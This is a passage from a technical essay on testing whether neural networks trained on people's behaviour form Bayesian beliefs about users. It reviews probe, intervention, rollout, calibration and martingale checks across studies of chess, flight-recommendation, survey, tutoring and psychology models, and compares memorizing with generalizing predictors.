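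Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on a network of the same design with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of the information was available without training the network. Leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050 also made the task easier. When Karvonen tried to predict exact ratings, the average error was 150 points for the trained model and 215 for the random one.

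These results are good evidence that the model learned to estimate skill, but they don't show that its estimate is a posterior. Showing that would require comparing the estimate with the exact probability of each rating given the moves, which nobody knows for human games.

Even where the exact posterior is known, a successful probe can be misleading. In the running example, the log odds that a user is of type B are

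$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} + n_{\text{long}}\log 7 - n_{\text{short}}\log 3$$

This is a linear function of the numbers of long and short choices. If a network stored only those two counts, a linear probe could learn the weights $\log 7$ and $-\log 3$ and output the correct 0.925 after two long choices. The probe would then be doing part of the inference. It would also learn the constant $\log(0.2/0.8)$, which is the population prior. So a network with an incorrect 50/50 prior could pass the test perfectly, because the probe would supply the right one. Rollouts from an empty history would expose the mistake, since about half of them, instead of a fifth, would settle near 70%.

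Control models help with the first of these problems. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a small language model trained on text with a planted hidden variable, which has eight possible states and changes as the text goes on. A linear map from the model's activations recovered the exact posterior over these states, with some noise. One control model fitted the posterior poorly but still allowed better-than-chance guesses about the current state. Training a probe to reproduce the exact posterior is therefore safer than training it to guess the true type, because a probe can often guess the type correctly from activations that don't contain the right uncertainty.

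In ordinary language models there is no exact posterior to train on. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large pretrained models for the geometric patterns that such beliefs would form. It notes that confirming what the patterns represent would require labels and evaluations that don't exist yet.

Researchers often get around the lack of labels by stating the user's attributes in the prompt and training probes on those prompts. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such probes transfer badly to natural conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, one scored 0.99 out of 1 on prompts with explicit cues but 0.43 on natural conversations, where a probe trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. The natural conversations were labeled with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user,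 so these scores measure agreement with what the model states rather than with the user's actual attributes. The results still suggest that a probe that detects "the user is a doctor" when the prompt says so may fail when the model has to infer it.

### A chess model that is told the player's skill

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, another chess model that predicts human moves. Unlike Karvonen's model, Maia-2 receives both players' ratings as input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It also receives the current position, but not the earlier moves. It therefore represents a user type without inferring one, so it contains no posterior over skill.

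Maia-2 gives the probability that a player of a given rating makes a given move, which is the likelihood in Bayesian terms. One could infer an unknown player's rating by using Maia-2 to compute the probability of each of the player's moves under all 11 rating categories, then combining these probabilities with a prior over ratings. This inference would happen outside the network, where anyone could inspect it.

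The study by Jiao and colleagues is still useful here because it shows that a network can represent a threat clearly while predicting a move that does not address it. They used more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones, and trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. At low ratings, however, the predicted move failed to deal with the relevant concept 94% of the time. The positions were chosen to contain mistakes, so the 94% figure does not apply to ordinary play.

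They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal activations into a move. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training that layer only on activations from the highest rating category still gave 80.0%. So the low-rating activations contained the information needed for a good move, in much the same form as the high-rating ones, but the original last layer didn't turn it into good moves, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

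### Overwriting a belief

Researchers test whether a network uses what it represents by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Karvonen averaged the chess model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the activations should make the model predict as if the players were stronger.

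Against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, the larger model won 16.7% of games that began with 20 random moves, counting draws as half a win. Adding the skill vector raised this to 43.2%. The model seems to have inferred that the players were weak, since the skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low skill. This inference is reasonable because in human games 20 terrible moves are strong evidence of terrible players. The model then predicted more terrible moves, though it was able to play better. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%.

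This is fairly convincing evidence that the model uses its estimate of skill. But if the vector represents a player's rating, adding it should make the model predict the moves that higher-rated people choose, including their typical mistakes. Karvonen measured wins and legal moves instead, so the vector might partly represent good play in general.

Holmov and colleagues tried to edit beliefs about users in general-purpose language models. They gave one copy of a model a conversation, compressed its activations into 128 numbers, and inserted these into a second copy that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first, so the 128 numbers had to contain the information those answers depended on.

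They could then change one attribute, such as the user's apparent income, by shifting these numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the model's answer about the attribute in 78% of tests. A comparable shift computed from the full activations did so in 21%, and a random shift in 13%. The edits also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time, which makes it hard to attribute a later change in behaviour to one particular belief. The main test covered only what the model said about the user. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changed a film recommendation or the hero of a story, but the flight experiments showed that a model's recommendations can be inconsistent with its stated beliefs.

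A quantity can also be easy to read but hard to change. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which studies models' own preferences rather than users', reports a small pilot with a 122-billion-parameter model. A probe's readings correlated with the model's preferences at 0.95, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction shifted the model's choices only about one-fifteenth as much as it did in a smaller model. The method might not suit the larger model's design, so the weak effect doesn't prove that the quantity plays no part in the model's choices.

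### Four requirements for the flight models

Tsvilodub and colleagues combined behavioural tests, probes and interventions on the flight models, where the exact posterior is known. They compared a version of Gemma 2 9B trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses with one trained on users' true choices, and set four increasingly difficult requirements.

| Requirement | Measure | Trained on guesses | Trained on true choices |
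|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as the Bayesian assistant would | Agreement with its recommendations | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Represents the right beliefs | KL divergence from the exact belief to the one a probe reads (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Acts on those beliefs | Balanced accuracy after a belief is overwritten (0.5 is chance) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turns beliefs into choices correctly | Agreement gained when an explicit rule makes the choice | 0.02 | 0.09 |

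**Acting like the assistant.** The model trained on guesses also matched the assistant's uncertainty better. The spread of its probabilities over the three flights correlated at 0.61 with the assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the other model. When one of the user's choices was random, neither model's agreement with the assistant changed significantly. When three were random, both models agreed with it less.

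For each of the four flight features, such as price, a probe read the model's probabilities for the five possible weights after four rounds. Up to layer 15 of 42, the probes did no better than giving all five weights equal probability, which has a divergence of about 0.66. The divergence fell sharply between layers 17 and 25 and then stayed level. At best, the probes reduced it from 0.66 by about three fifths for the model trained on guesses and about two fifths for the model trained on true choices.

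The probes recovered almost nothing from the original Gemma. This control is important because a probe can do some of the inference itself. It suggests that the two kinds of training added something to the activations, though that could be a summary of the evidence rather than a finished posterior. The probes also read one feature at a time, so they couldn't show whether the models had learned how the four preferences depend on one another.

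The match between the decoded and exact beliefs was not significantly related to the match between the model's choice probabilities and the assistant's. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the beliefs irrelevant. For instance, if three flights are almost equally good, choosing between them is hard even with a correct belief.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the model acts on these beliefs by inserting them into its activations. For a belief such as "this user strongly prefers short flights", they averaged the model's activations over the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian assistant held the belief most strongly. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's own activations at eight layers and 33 positions in the text. The corresponding change in the Bayesian assistant altered its recommendation in 31% to 38% of cases. *Balanced accuracy*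 is the average of two rates: how often the model switched to the right flight when the assistant switched, and how often the model kept its recommendation when the assistant kept its own. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5.

The model trained on guesses scored 0.77, and inserting random numbers of the same size had almost no effect. In most of its failures, the model didn't change its recommendation. When it did, it chose the right flight 83% to 85% of the time, whether the new belief was very different from the old one or only slightly different. Replacing the activations completely instead of mixing them made the model switch more often, both when it should and when it shouldn't. In a preliminary test on one feature, the share of cases where it correctly switched rose from 0.82 to 0.96, and the share where it correctly kept its recommendation fell from 0.85 to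 0.77.

In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but overwriting it had no effect on the recommendation, presumably because the model had already used the information in earlier layers.

The score of 0.52 for the model trained on true choices is weaker evidence. It's close to chance, and so is the average of 0.54 from the separate results for each feature. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that this model doesn't use its encoded beliefs. But they chose the layers and positions for the edit using the other model, so this one might use its beliefs at different layers or positions.

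**Swapping beliefs.** They also inserted each model's beliefs into the other. The beliefs of the model trained on guesses raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse swap lowered the guess-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. This suggests that the models differ both in how good their beliefs are and in how they use them. If only the quality of the beliefs differed, the first swap should have raised the score to 0.77, and if only their use differed, the second swap should have done no harm. Part of the loss could come from the models storing beliefs in slightly different forms, which would make any swap work less well. Both were trained from the same starting model, so the forms are probably similar, but the experiment doesn't check this.

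**Turning beliefs into choices.** To test the last requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the beliefs read by the probes into the Bayesian assistant's explicit rule, which picks the flight with the highest expected score. For the model trained on guesses, the rule's choices matched the assistant's 86% of the time, only two points more than the model's own recommendations did. The model was therefore making nearly the best use of its beliefs, at least as far as the probe could read them. For the model trained on true choices, the rule's choices matched 78% of the time, nine points more than the model's own, so that model seems to have encoded information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations.

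Some of those nine points may come from the probe. It was trained on exact posteriors, so it could have turned a rough summary of the evidence into a better belief than the model had. This is less of a concern for the first model's small gap, because help from the probe would have made that gap larger.

The pattern is similar in Llama 3.1 8B but doesn't hold in Qwen 2.5 7B. With Llama, the explicit rule gained 3 points for the version trained on guesses and 10 for the one trained on true choices, much as with Gemma. With Qwen, it gained 7 and 6, so training on guesses didn't make the model use its beliefs more fully. Overwriting beliefs in the Qwen version trained on guesses also gave results near chance. Earlier tests had already found that Qwen stated useless beliefs while making much better recommendations. The evidence that training on the assistant's guesses creates beliefs that a model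 uses therefore comes mainly from Gemma, with some support from Llama.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether Gemma keeps a running belief. Bayes' rule allows an assistant to update after each round and then discard the evidence, or to combine all the evidence at the end. The researchers blocked parts of the network's attention so that information could flow in only one of these ways. Agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when the model could only combine the evidence at the end, and to 0.56 when it could only update round by round. Because both restrictions lowered agreement, neither method describes the model exactly, but it seems closer to recomputing its belief from the whole history. That would also help explain why editing a single position in the text had no effect.

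### What each method can establish

Rollouts test whether a network predicts as the posterior would, and they test this much more thoroughly than single predictions because they cover whole futures and also recover the prior. They can't show how the network works internally, since two networks with identical outputs would give identical rollouts even if they computed those outputs differently. Aswadi and colleagues describe the recovered posterior as the one the model has "internalized". That description is fair if a belief is just a consistent way of predicting, but an overseer who wants to find the belief inside the network and monitor it needs more than rollouts.

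Probes test whether the network holds something like the posterior. The evidence is strongest when the probe reproduces the exact posterior and fails on a suitable control model. Even then, the network may hold only a summary, such as counts. That may not matter much for monitoring, as long as the tester remembers that the probe could be correcting the network's prior.

Only interventions directly test whether the network uses the information in its activations. If an edit produces the expected change and a random edit of the same size doesn't, the network almost certainly uses something in the edited activations. If the edit changes nothing, the network may still use the information, because the researchers may have edited the wrong place.

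The size of the change matters too. Suppose that in the running example, a user has chosen one long and one short answer, and the network predicts another long choice with probability 0.321. If we replace its belief with that of a network that has seen two long choices, the prediction should rise to 0.655. A rise to only 0.5 would show that the network uses the belief but gives it too little weight, while a rise to 0.9 would show that it gives the belief too much. Balanced accuracy can't detect either error unless the error changes which option the network considers more likely. The full test would take an afternoon for a two-type population, and it would be a sensible way to check any probe or editing method before a developer relied on it for real users.

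## Testing on real people, where no exact answer exists

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a real person, but developers can still run four checks using the recorded answers of people they kept out of training. They can measure log loss after histories of each length, test calibration at each length, see whether predictions change when they shuffle the history, and see whether predictions drift when they feed the model its own generated answers. The last two checks need no further data, but they only compare the model's predictions with one another, so a model can pass both and still predict people's answers poorly.

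The running example shows why a developer needs more than one check. The table compares the correct predictor with three faulty ones. The first always predicts 0.22. The second updates correctly but starts from a 50/50 prior. The third treats the more likely type as certain, so it predicts 0.1 for a stranger and 0.7 after a single long choice. Shuffling the history would not expose any of them, because their predictions don't depend on its order.

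| Predictor | Log loss on 1st choice (bits) | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | Calibrated? | Free of drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.650 | yes | yes |
| Always 0.22 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | yes | yes |
| 50/50 prior | 0.866 | 0.738 | 0.685 | no | yes |
| Commits to one type | 0.849 | 0.732 | 0.713 | no | no |

### Log loss, calibration and order

If log loss on held-out people falls as the history grows, the model is probably getting something useful from the history. The developer should measure this on the same people and the same target answers, giving the model none, one, two and then more of each person's earlier answers. Otherwise the loss might fall only because people with long records are easier to predict.

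With real people, we don't have the top row of the table. A developer who saw losses of 0.866, 0.738 and 0.685 would know that the model adapts, but not that 0.650 was possible on the third choice. When the loss levels off, the model may have learned everything the history reveals about a person, or it may just have stopped learning. Comparing models is more informative, because the entropy part of the loss is the same for all of them. Log loss can therefore rank two models correctly even though nobody knows how far either is from the best possible one. This makes it worth building a strong model to compare against, such as an explicit Bayesian model.

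To test calibration, the developer groups predictions by their stated probability and compares each group with what people did, separately for each history length. Among users to whom the committing predictor gives 0.7 after one choice, only 48% choose long next. After ten choices the figure is about 70%, because by then the user's type is usually clear. Pooling all lengths would hide much of the early error. (Calibration can also hold for people in general and fail within a subgroup.)

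Order sensitivity can be tested by shuffling a person's earlier question-and-answer pairs and comparing the predictions. Suppose that for a history of one long and one short choice, a network predicts 0.25 in one order and 0.39 in the other, where the right answer is 0.321 for both. These errors add an average of only 0.017 bits of loss. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.32 and removes nearly all of that extra loss. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the average extra loss from using a single order equals the extra loss of the order-averaged prediction plus a term that is never negative. The paper treats order sensitivity as a source of loss that can be measured, and that averaging over several orders can reduce.

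The comparison should be between predictions for the same person, because an overall rate could stay the same while many individual recommendations changed in opposite directions. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured an overall rate of this kind, the agreement with the Bayesian assistant after shuffling.

### The martingale property

After two long choices, the correct forecast of another is 0.655. Suppose the model generates the user's third answer itself, adds it to the history and forecasts again. If the generated answer is long, the new forecast is 0.693, and if it is short, 0.582. As with any Bayesian predictor, the weighted average of these has to equal the original forecast:

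$$0.655 \times 0.693 + 0.345 \times 0.582 = 0.655$$

Statisticians call this the *martingale property*, after their term for a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In general, it says that

$$P(x_{n+1}=\text{long} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{x} P(x_{n+1}=x \mid x_{1:n})\,P(x_{n+2}=\text{long} \mid x_{1:n}, x_{n+1}=x)$$

By the rules of probability, the right-hand side is the forecast for the answer *after* the next one. The property therefore means that the forecasts for the next answer and the one after it are equal. This must be true if the sequence is exchangeable, because reordering the answers doesn't change their probability. Intuitively, a generated answer contains no new information about the user, so conditioning on it shouldn't change the forecast on average.

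The committing predictor fails this check. After one long choice, it forecasts 0.7. Another long choice leaves the forecast at 0.7, but a short one makes type A the more likely type and lowers the forecast to 0.1. The average is therefore $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.52$ rather than 0.7. A developer could discover this failure without any real answers, but only by testing suitable histories. After two long choices, the same predictor passes because no single further choice would make it switch types.

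The constant predictor and the 50/50 predictor both pass the check after every history, because each is a correct Bayesian predictor for some population, though not for this one. Repeating the check with real answers instead of generated ones reveals the wrong prior. The 50/50 predictor's average forecast is 0.40 before it has seen any of a person's choices and falls to 0.33 after it has seen one real choice from each person.

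*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests the property by regressing the change in a belief on the belief's starting value. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, and a negative slope means they tend to fall back. For the committing predictor, the slope between the first and second real choices is −0.52, a sign of overreaction.

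### How general language models did

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used the martingale property to test general language models and concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. One of their examples is a drug trial in which a company has results from 50 of 100 patients. The company asks a language model to generate the other 50 outcomes and uses the completed data to decide whether to continue. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates outcomes, the decision depends partly on evidence the model made up. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

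They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The models received data of three kinds and then continued the sequence:

- **Coin flips** with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of one outcome. After 50 flips, the models generated another 25 or 100.
- **Numbers** from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 numbers, the models generated 50 more.
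- **Patients** described in words, each with or without a symptom and a disease. The disease was present in 70% of patients with the symptom and 30% of those without it. After 80 patients, the models generated 40 more.

For each case, they measured whether the average generated value changed between early and late steps. They also tested whether a generated value predicted later changes. They compared both statistics with the range a Bayesian model would produce with the same number of rollouts.

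On coin flips, most models stayed within this range for 25 steps, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they left it more often over 100 steps. On numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly even in the short rollouts. On patient data, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated. Falck and colleagues also measured how fast each model's uncertainty about the coin shrank as it saw more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips.

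The failures on long rollouts are less serious than they look because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step rollouts and 63% of 100-step rollouts. These failures are still a problem for anyone who wants to infer a posterior by sampling hundreds of future answers from a model, but they are weaker evidence about its next prediction. The short-rollout failures on numbers and patients are harder to dismiss.

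Chlon and colleagues accept that such models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much this adds to their log loss. They gave Qwen2.5 models random sequences of zeros and ones, and mixed each model's predictions with 1% of a uniform distribution to rule out extreme losses. After 256 symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.020 bits per symbol higher than a Bayesian predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter model's was 0.011 higher. These differences are small next to the total loss, but they are several times the roughly 0.003 bits per symbol that the Bayesian predictor itself loses at that point by not knowing the exact rate. Almost any sensible method also gives nearly the same answer after so many observations, so it is more informative that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies when there were few observations.

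Tests of newer models have given mixed results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the input. Llama's average forecast drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift, and so did training the model to match its own later forecasts. Coin flips showed almost the reverse pattern, with short rollouts being safer, but those rollouts began after 50 observations, whereas these began with none.

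Less drift didn't always mean better probabilities. On one set of common-sense questions, adding the five starting answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure calibration.

He and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 4, DeepSeek and Gemini on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A second model rated how strongly each model's text supported a claim at the start and end of its reasoning. The slope was positive in most conditions, so the reasoning tended to reinforce the model's initial view. Steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. Random errors in the ratings of the starting belief would push the slope down, which makes a positive result more convincing.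 There seem to be no published martingale tests of the leading models of late 2026.

### Why a trained user model is a different case

None of these results concerns a network trained on many users' histories. A general language model has learned from all kinds of text, most of it not exchangeable, and has to infer from the prompt that a list contains independent coin flips. The optimality result doesn't guarantee that it will treat such a list correctly. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the work of Falck and colleagues, that transformers can learn to be Bayesian predictors but whether they do depends on their training.

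Specially trained networks seem to behave better, though not perfectly. *Position* (2025), a paper about networks trained on simulated data to make Bayesian predictions, reports that their stated uncertainty shrinks slightly over the first few generated steps, which violates the martingale property, and is stable after that. Rollouts from the small coin-flip transformer that Aswadi and colleagues trained closely followed the exact posterior. Both cases used simulated data, so they support the reply to Falck and colleagues but don't show that it holds for models of people.

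### A language model trained on people's answers

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained and tested a language model on real people. They used three sets of data:

- **OpinionQA** has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on political topics such as abortion and automation, with answers from American survey respondents.
- **EEDI** has 938 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an online tutoring service, with students' answers.
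- **Twenty Questions** has 800 objects, such as a banana or a violin, and 1,200 questions about them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the answers, so the "user" here is an object.

They put 70% of the people or objects into training and 15% each into validation and testing. For each person, they combined all the questions and answers in random order into one text, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict each answer from everything before it, with the loss computed only on the answers. This training meets the requirements of the optimality result because each sequence covers one person and has no label for the type of person.

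In each of 10,000 trials, they picked an unseen person, 20 questions that the system could ask and 5 other "target" questions whose answers it had to predict. They compared their system with the original Llama, which asked random questions, and with a version trained by an older method called in-context tuning, which chose questions worded similarly to the targets. The table shows accuracy on the target questions after each system had asked four questions.

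| System | OpinionQA | EEDI |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 60.1% |
| In-context tuning | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' system | 59.9% | 67.8% |

On all three datasets, the system's accuracy rose and its log loss fell as it asked more questions. In-context tuning didn't always improve with more answers, so a longer history alone didn't guarantee better predictions.

Wang and colleagues tested calibration after one, four and eight questions, sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence. In all three datasets, accuracy was close to the model's confidence at each length, and both rose by about the same amount as the number of questions increased, as expected from correct inference. They assumed that order didn't matter and shuffled the training texts accordingly, but they didn't report whether shuffling a test history changed the predictions, and they didn't test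 the martingale property. The evidence that their model approximates a posterior is therefore good on two of the four checks and missing on the other two.

### Choosing the next question

The system uses its own uncertainty to decide what to ask. Let $Z$ be the answers to predict, $h$ the history so far and $x$ a question the system could ask. The *expected information gain* is the average amount by which the answer $Y$ would reduce uncertainty about $Z$:

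$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H(Z \mid h) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[H(Z \mid h, x, Y)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy. Because $Y$ is unknown until the user answers, the system simulates possible answers from its own predictions, calculates the remaining uncertainty after each, and takes the average.

In the running example, let $Z$ be a stranger's next choice, which has an entropy of 0.760 bits. Observing one other choice first would reduce this to 0.688 bits on average, a gain of 0.072. Suppose the assistant could instead ask, "Do you usually want the full detail?", and that 5% of type A users and 95% of type B users would say yes. This question has a gain of 0.157 bits, about twice as much. A question that everyone answers at random has the least predictable answer but a gain of zero, so it would be a mistake to choose the question with the most uncertain answer.

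The simplest policy is greedy: ask the question with the highest gain, add the answer to the history and repeat. Wang and colleagues prove that, under the model's own predictions, this policy gains at least 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of the information that the best possible set of questions would provide. The proof assumes that each extra question adds less when more is already known. A trained network may not satisfy this assumption, but their measurements were consistent with it. Another policy, which needs more computation, simulates several questions and answers ahead. It did better than the greedy policy in every comparison, and both did better than random questions.

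Choosing questions well helped most in predicting unusual answers. Wang and colleagues separately analyzed answers that less than 30% of the population would give, such as a mistake on a problem that most students find easy. In EEDI and Twenty Questions, the relative gain over random questions was more than ten times as large for these answers as for all answers, and in OpinionQA it was five times as large. This makes sense because the population prior already predicts common answers fairly well, so evidence about the individual matters most when they differ from the majority. The ratios may exaggerate the effect, because if accuracy on rare answers starts out low, even a few extra percentage points are a large relative gain.

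In their most revealing comparison, Wang and colleagues used expected information gain to choose questions for all three models in Twenty Questions. Compared with random questions, this reduced the original Llama's accuracy on the rare answers by almost 15%. It made almost no difference with in-context tuning and helped a lot with their own training. This is indirect evidence about the models' beliefs, since the calculation works only if a model's simulated answers and updates are roughly right. It also supports treating a model trained on many people as a different case from a general chatbot, because both started from the same weights. It is less clear why in-context tuning didn't help, since it also trains a model to predict an answer from earlier ones. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues' method trains on every answer in the sequence, which provides far more training examples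 at each history length.

### Students and the Bayesian competitor

Education researchers have compared trained networks with an explicit Bayesian model for more than a decade. In *knowledge tracing*, a tutoring program predicts whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered each skill. It uses four probabilities per skill: that the student had mastered it before starting, that the student learns it at each exercise, that a student who hasn't mastered it guesses correctly, and that a student who has mastered it makes a mistake. The method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of mastery after every answer.

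In 2015, Piech and colleagues introduced *deep knowledge tracing*, which gives a student's whole sequence of exercises and results to a recurrent network, an older kind of sequence model. With 50 skills, it had about 250,000 parameters, compared with 200 for the classic method. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On Assistments, a standard school mathematics dataset, they reported an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for the classic method.

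Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, examined where the network's advantage came from. Part of it seems to have come from an unfair comparison. When they scored the classic method the same way as the network, it reached 0.73. Allowing for forgetting in the model raised this to 0.83, since a run of recent mistakes could then count against mastery. They also let the model group related exercises into skills and gave each student a hidden ability that affects guesses and slips in every skill. The model infers a new student's ability the way a Bayesian predictor infers a user's type. Students' accuracy on earlier skills correlated at 0.39 with their accuracy on the next one, which justified adding the ability to the model.

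| Data | Extended Bayesian model | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Assistments | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| College engineering | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| School Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average the two did about equally well. The addition that mattered was forgetting for Assistments, grouping exercises for the simulated students, and ability for the engineering course. Khajah and colleagues concluded that the network had succeeded by flexibly picking up regularities like these, not by discovering new representations of knowledge. They also acknowledged that the network's designers did not have to identify these regularities themselves.

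*Knowledge Tracing Machines* (2018) cites several replications in which simpler statistical models matched the network, while *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) concludes that the network's advantage was real but smaller than first reported. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, Vie and Kashima (2023) interpret the network as a version of a standard testing model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's abilities and the question. They found that replacing the network's output stage with a simpler one could improve its predictions.

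Equal AUC scores don't show that the network and the Bayesian model assign the same probabilities. AUC depends only on how a model ranks its predictions, so halving every probability would leave the score unchanged but make the model poorly calibrated. Comparing their log loss after one answer, after two, and so on would be a better test.

The checks on order and drift do not apply to people whose behaviour changes, such as students who are learning. Suppose a student has mastered a skill with probability 0.4 and, if not, learns it with probability 0.2 at each exercise. The student guesses correctly 20% of the time without the skill and slips 10% of the time with it. The probability of a correct answer is 0.48 on the next exercise and 0.564 on the one after, because the student may learn in between. A correct model's forecasts should therefore drift, and they should depend on the order of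 the student's answers. The developer needs to decide whether people's behaviour is stable before treating a failure of either check as a fault.

### Centaur and the length of a participant's history

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the largest model of this kind. Its data come from 160 psychological experiments, including gambling tasks, memory tests and games in which people learn by trial and error. They contain more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, written out as text. To make Centaur, Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 90% of the participants in each experiment, computing the loss only on people's responses. They tested it on the remaining participants.

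Centaur's average log loss on these unseen people was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models psychologists had built for each experiment. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice a person actually made. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to generate whole sessions without any human choices, much like rollouts from an empty history. In one learning task, some people mostly repeat actions that earned a reward, others plan using their knowledge of the task, and many do both. Centaur's simulated participants showed a similar spread, with clusters at both ends. A model of the average participant wouldn't produce these clusters, so this is some evidence that Centaur has learned how people vary. The comparison covers one task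 and one measure of behaviour.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects to presenting Centaur as progress towards a unified theory of the mind, and argues that it leads instead to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Pirolli also notes that the published Centaur paper makes weaker claims than an earlier version did. The objection is about explanation, so it doesn't count against using Centaur to forecast choices. But it does apply to inferring from good forecasts that the network contains a belief about the participant.

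Centaur's average scores don't show whether its predictions improve as it reads more of a participant's history. Even if its loss fell over a session, that might only be because people settle into habits as they learn a task, which could make them easier to predict. A fairer test would replace a participant's earlier choices with those of someone else who had faced the same options and received the same rewards. If Centaur adapts to the individual, its predictions should get worse after the swap, and the drop in accuracy should be larger for longer histories. Xu and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test when they swapped vectors between survey respondents.

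## How many training users are enough

The proof that the best predictor is Bayesian assumes that the loss is averaged over a whole population of users. A developer can only average over the users in the training records. The optimal predictor for those $M$ users has a prior that gives each of them a probability of $1/M$ and everyone else zero, so it treats every new user as one of them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call this the *memorizing* predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The *generalizing* predictor uses the distribution that the training users came from as its prior.

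### Three training users

Suppose that, unlike in the running example, users' rates of choosing long answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The developer has trained on just three users, with rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A new user chooses the long answer 70 times in 100.

This record is about 1,260 times as probable at a rate of 0.5 as at 0.9, and at 0.1 it is practically impossible. The memorizing posterior therefore puts over 99.9% probability on the user with rate 0.5 and predicts 0.50 for the next choice. The generalizing posterior is Beta(71, 31), which predicts $71/102 = 0.70$.

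| New user's record | Memorizing prediction | Generalizing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 long choices in 10 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 75 in 100 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

More evidence makes the memorizing predictor worse here. After ten choices it still splits its probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and the weighted average happens to be about right. After a hundred it puts nearly all its probability on 0.5, which is wrong. If five more of those hundred choices had been long, it would have put nearly all of it on 0.9, which is also wrong. If the user's true rate is 0.7, its expected log loss on the next choice is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.61 for the generalizing predictor.

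The memorizing predictor is more accurate on the three training users than the generalizing one. Uncertainty about which of the three users it is predicting adds at most $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats to its loss over a whole history. The generalizing predictor allows for every rate between 0 and 1, which adds about 1.9 nats to its loss over the first hundred choices. Training on these three users therefore favours the memorizing predictor, even though it is worse for everyone else.

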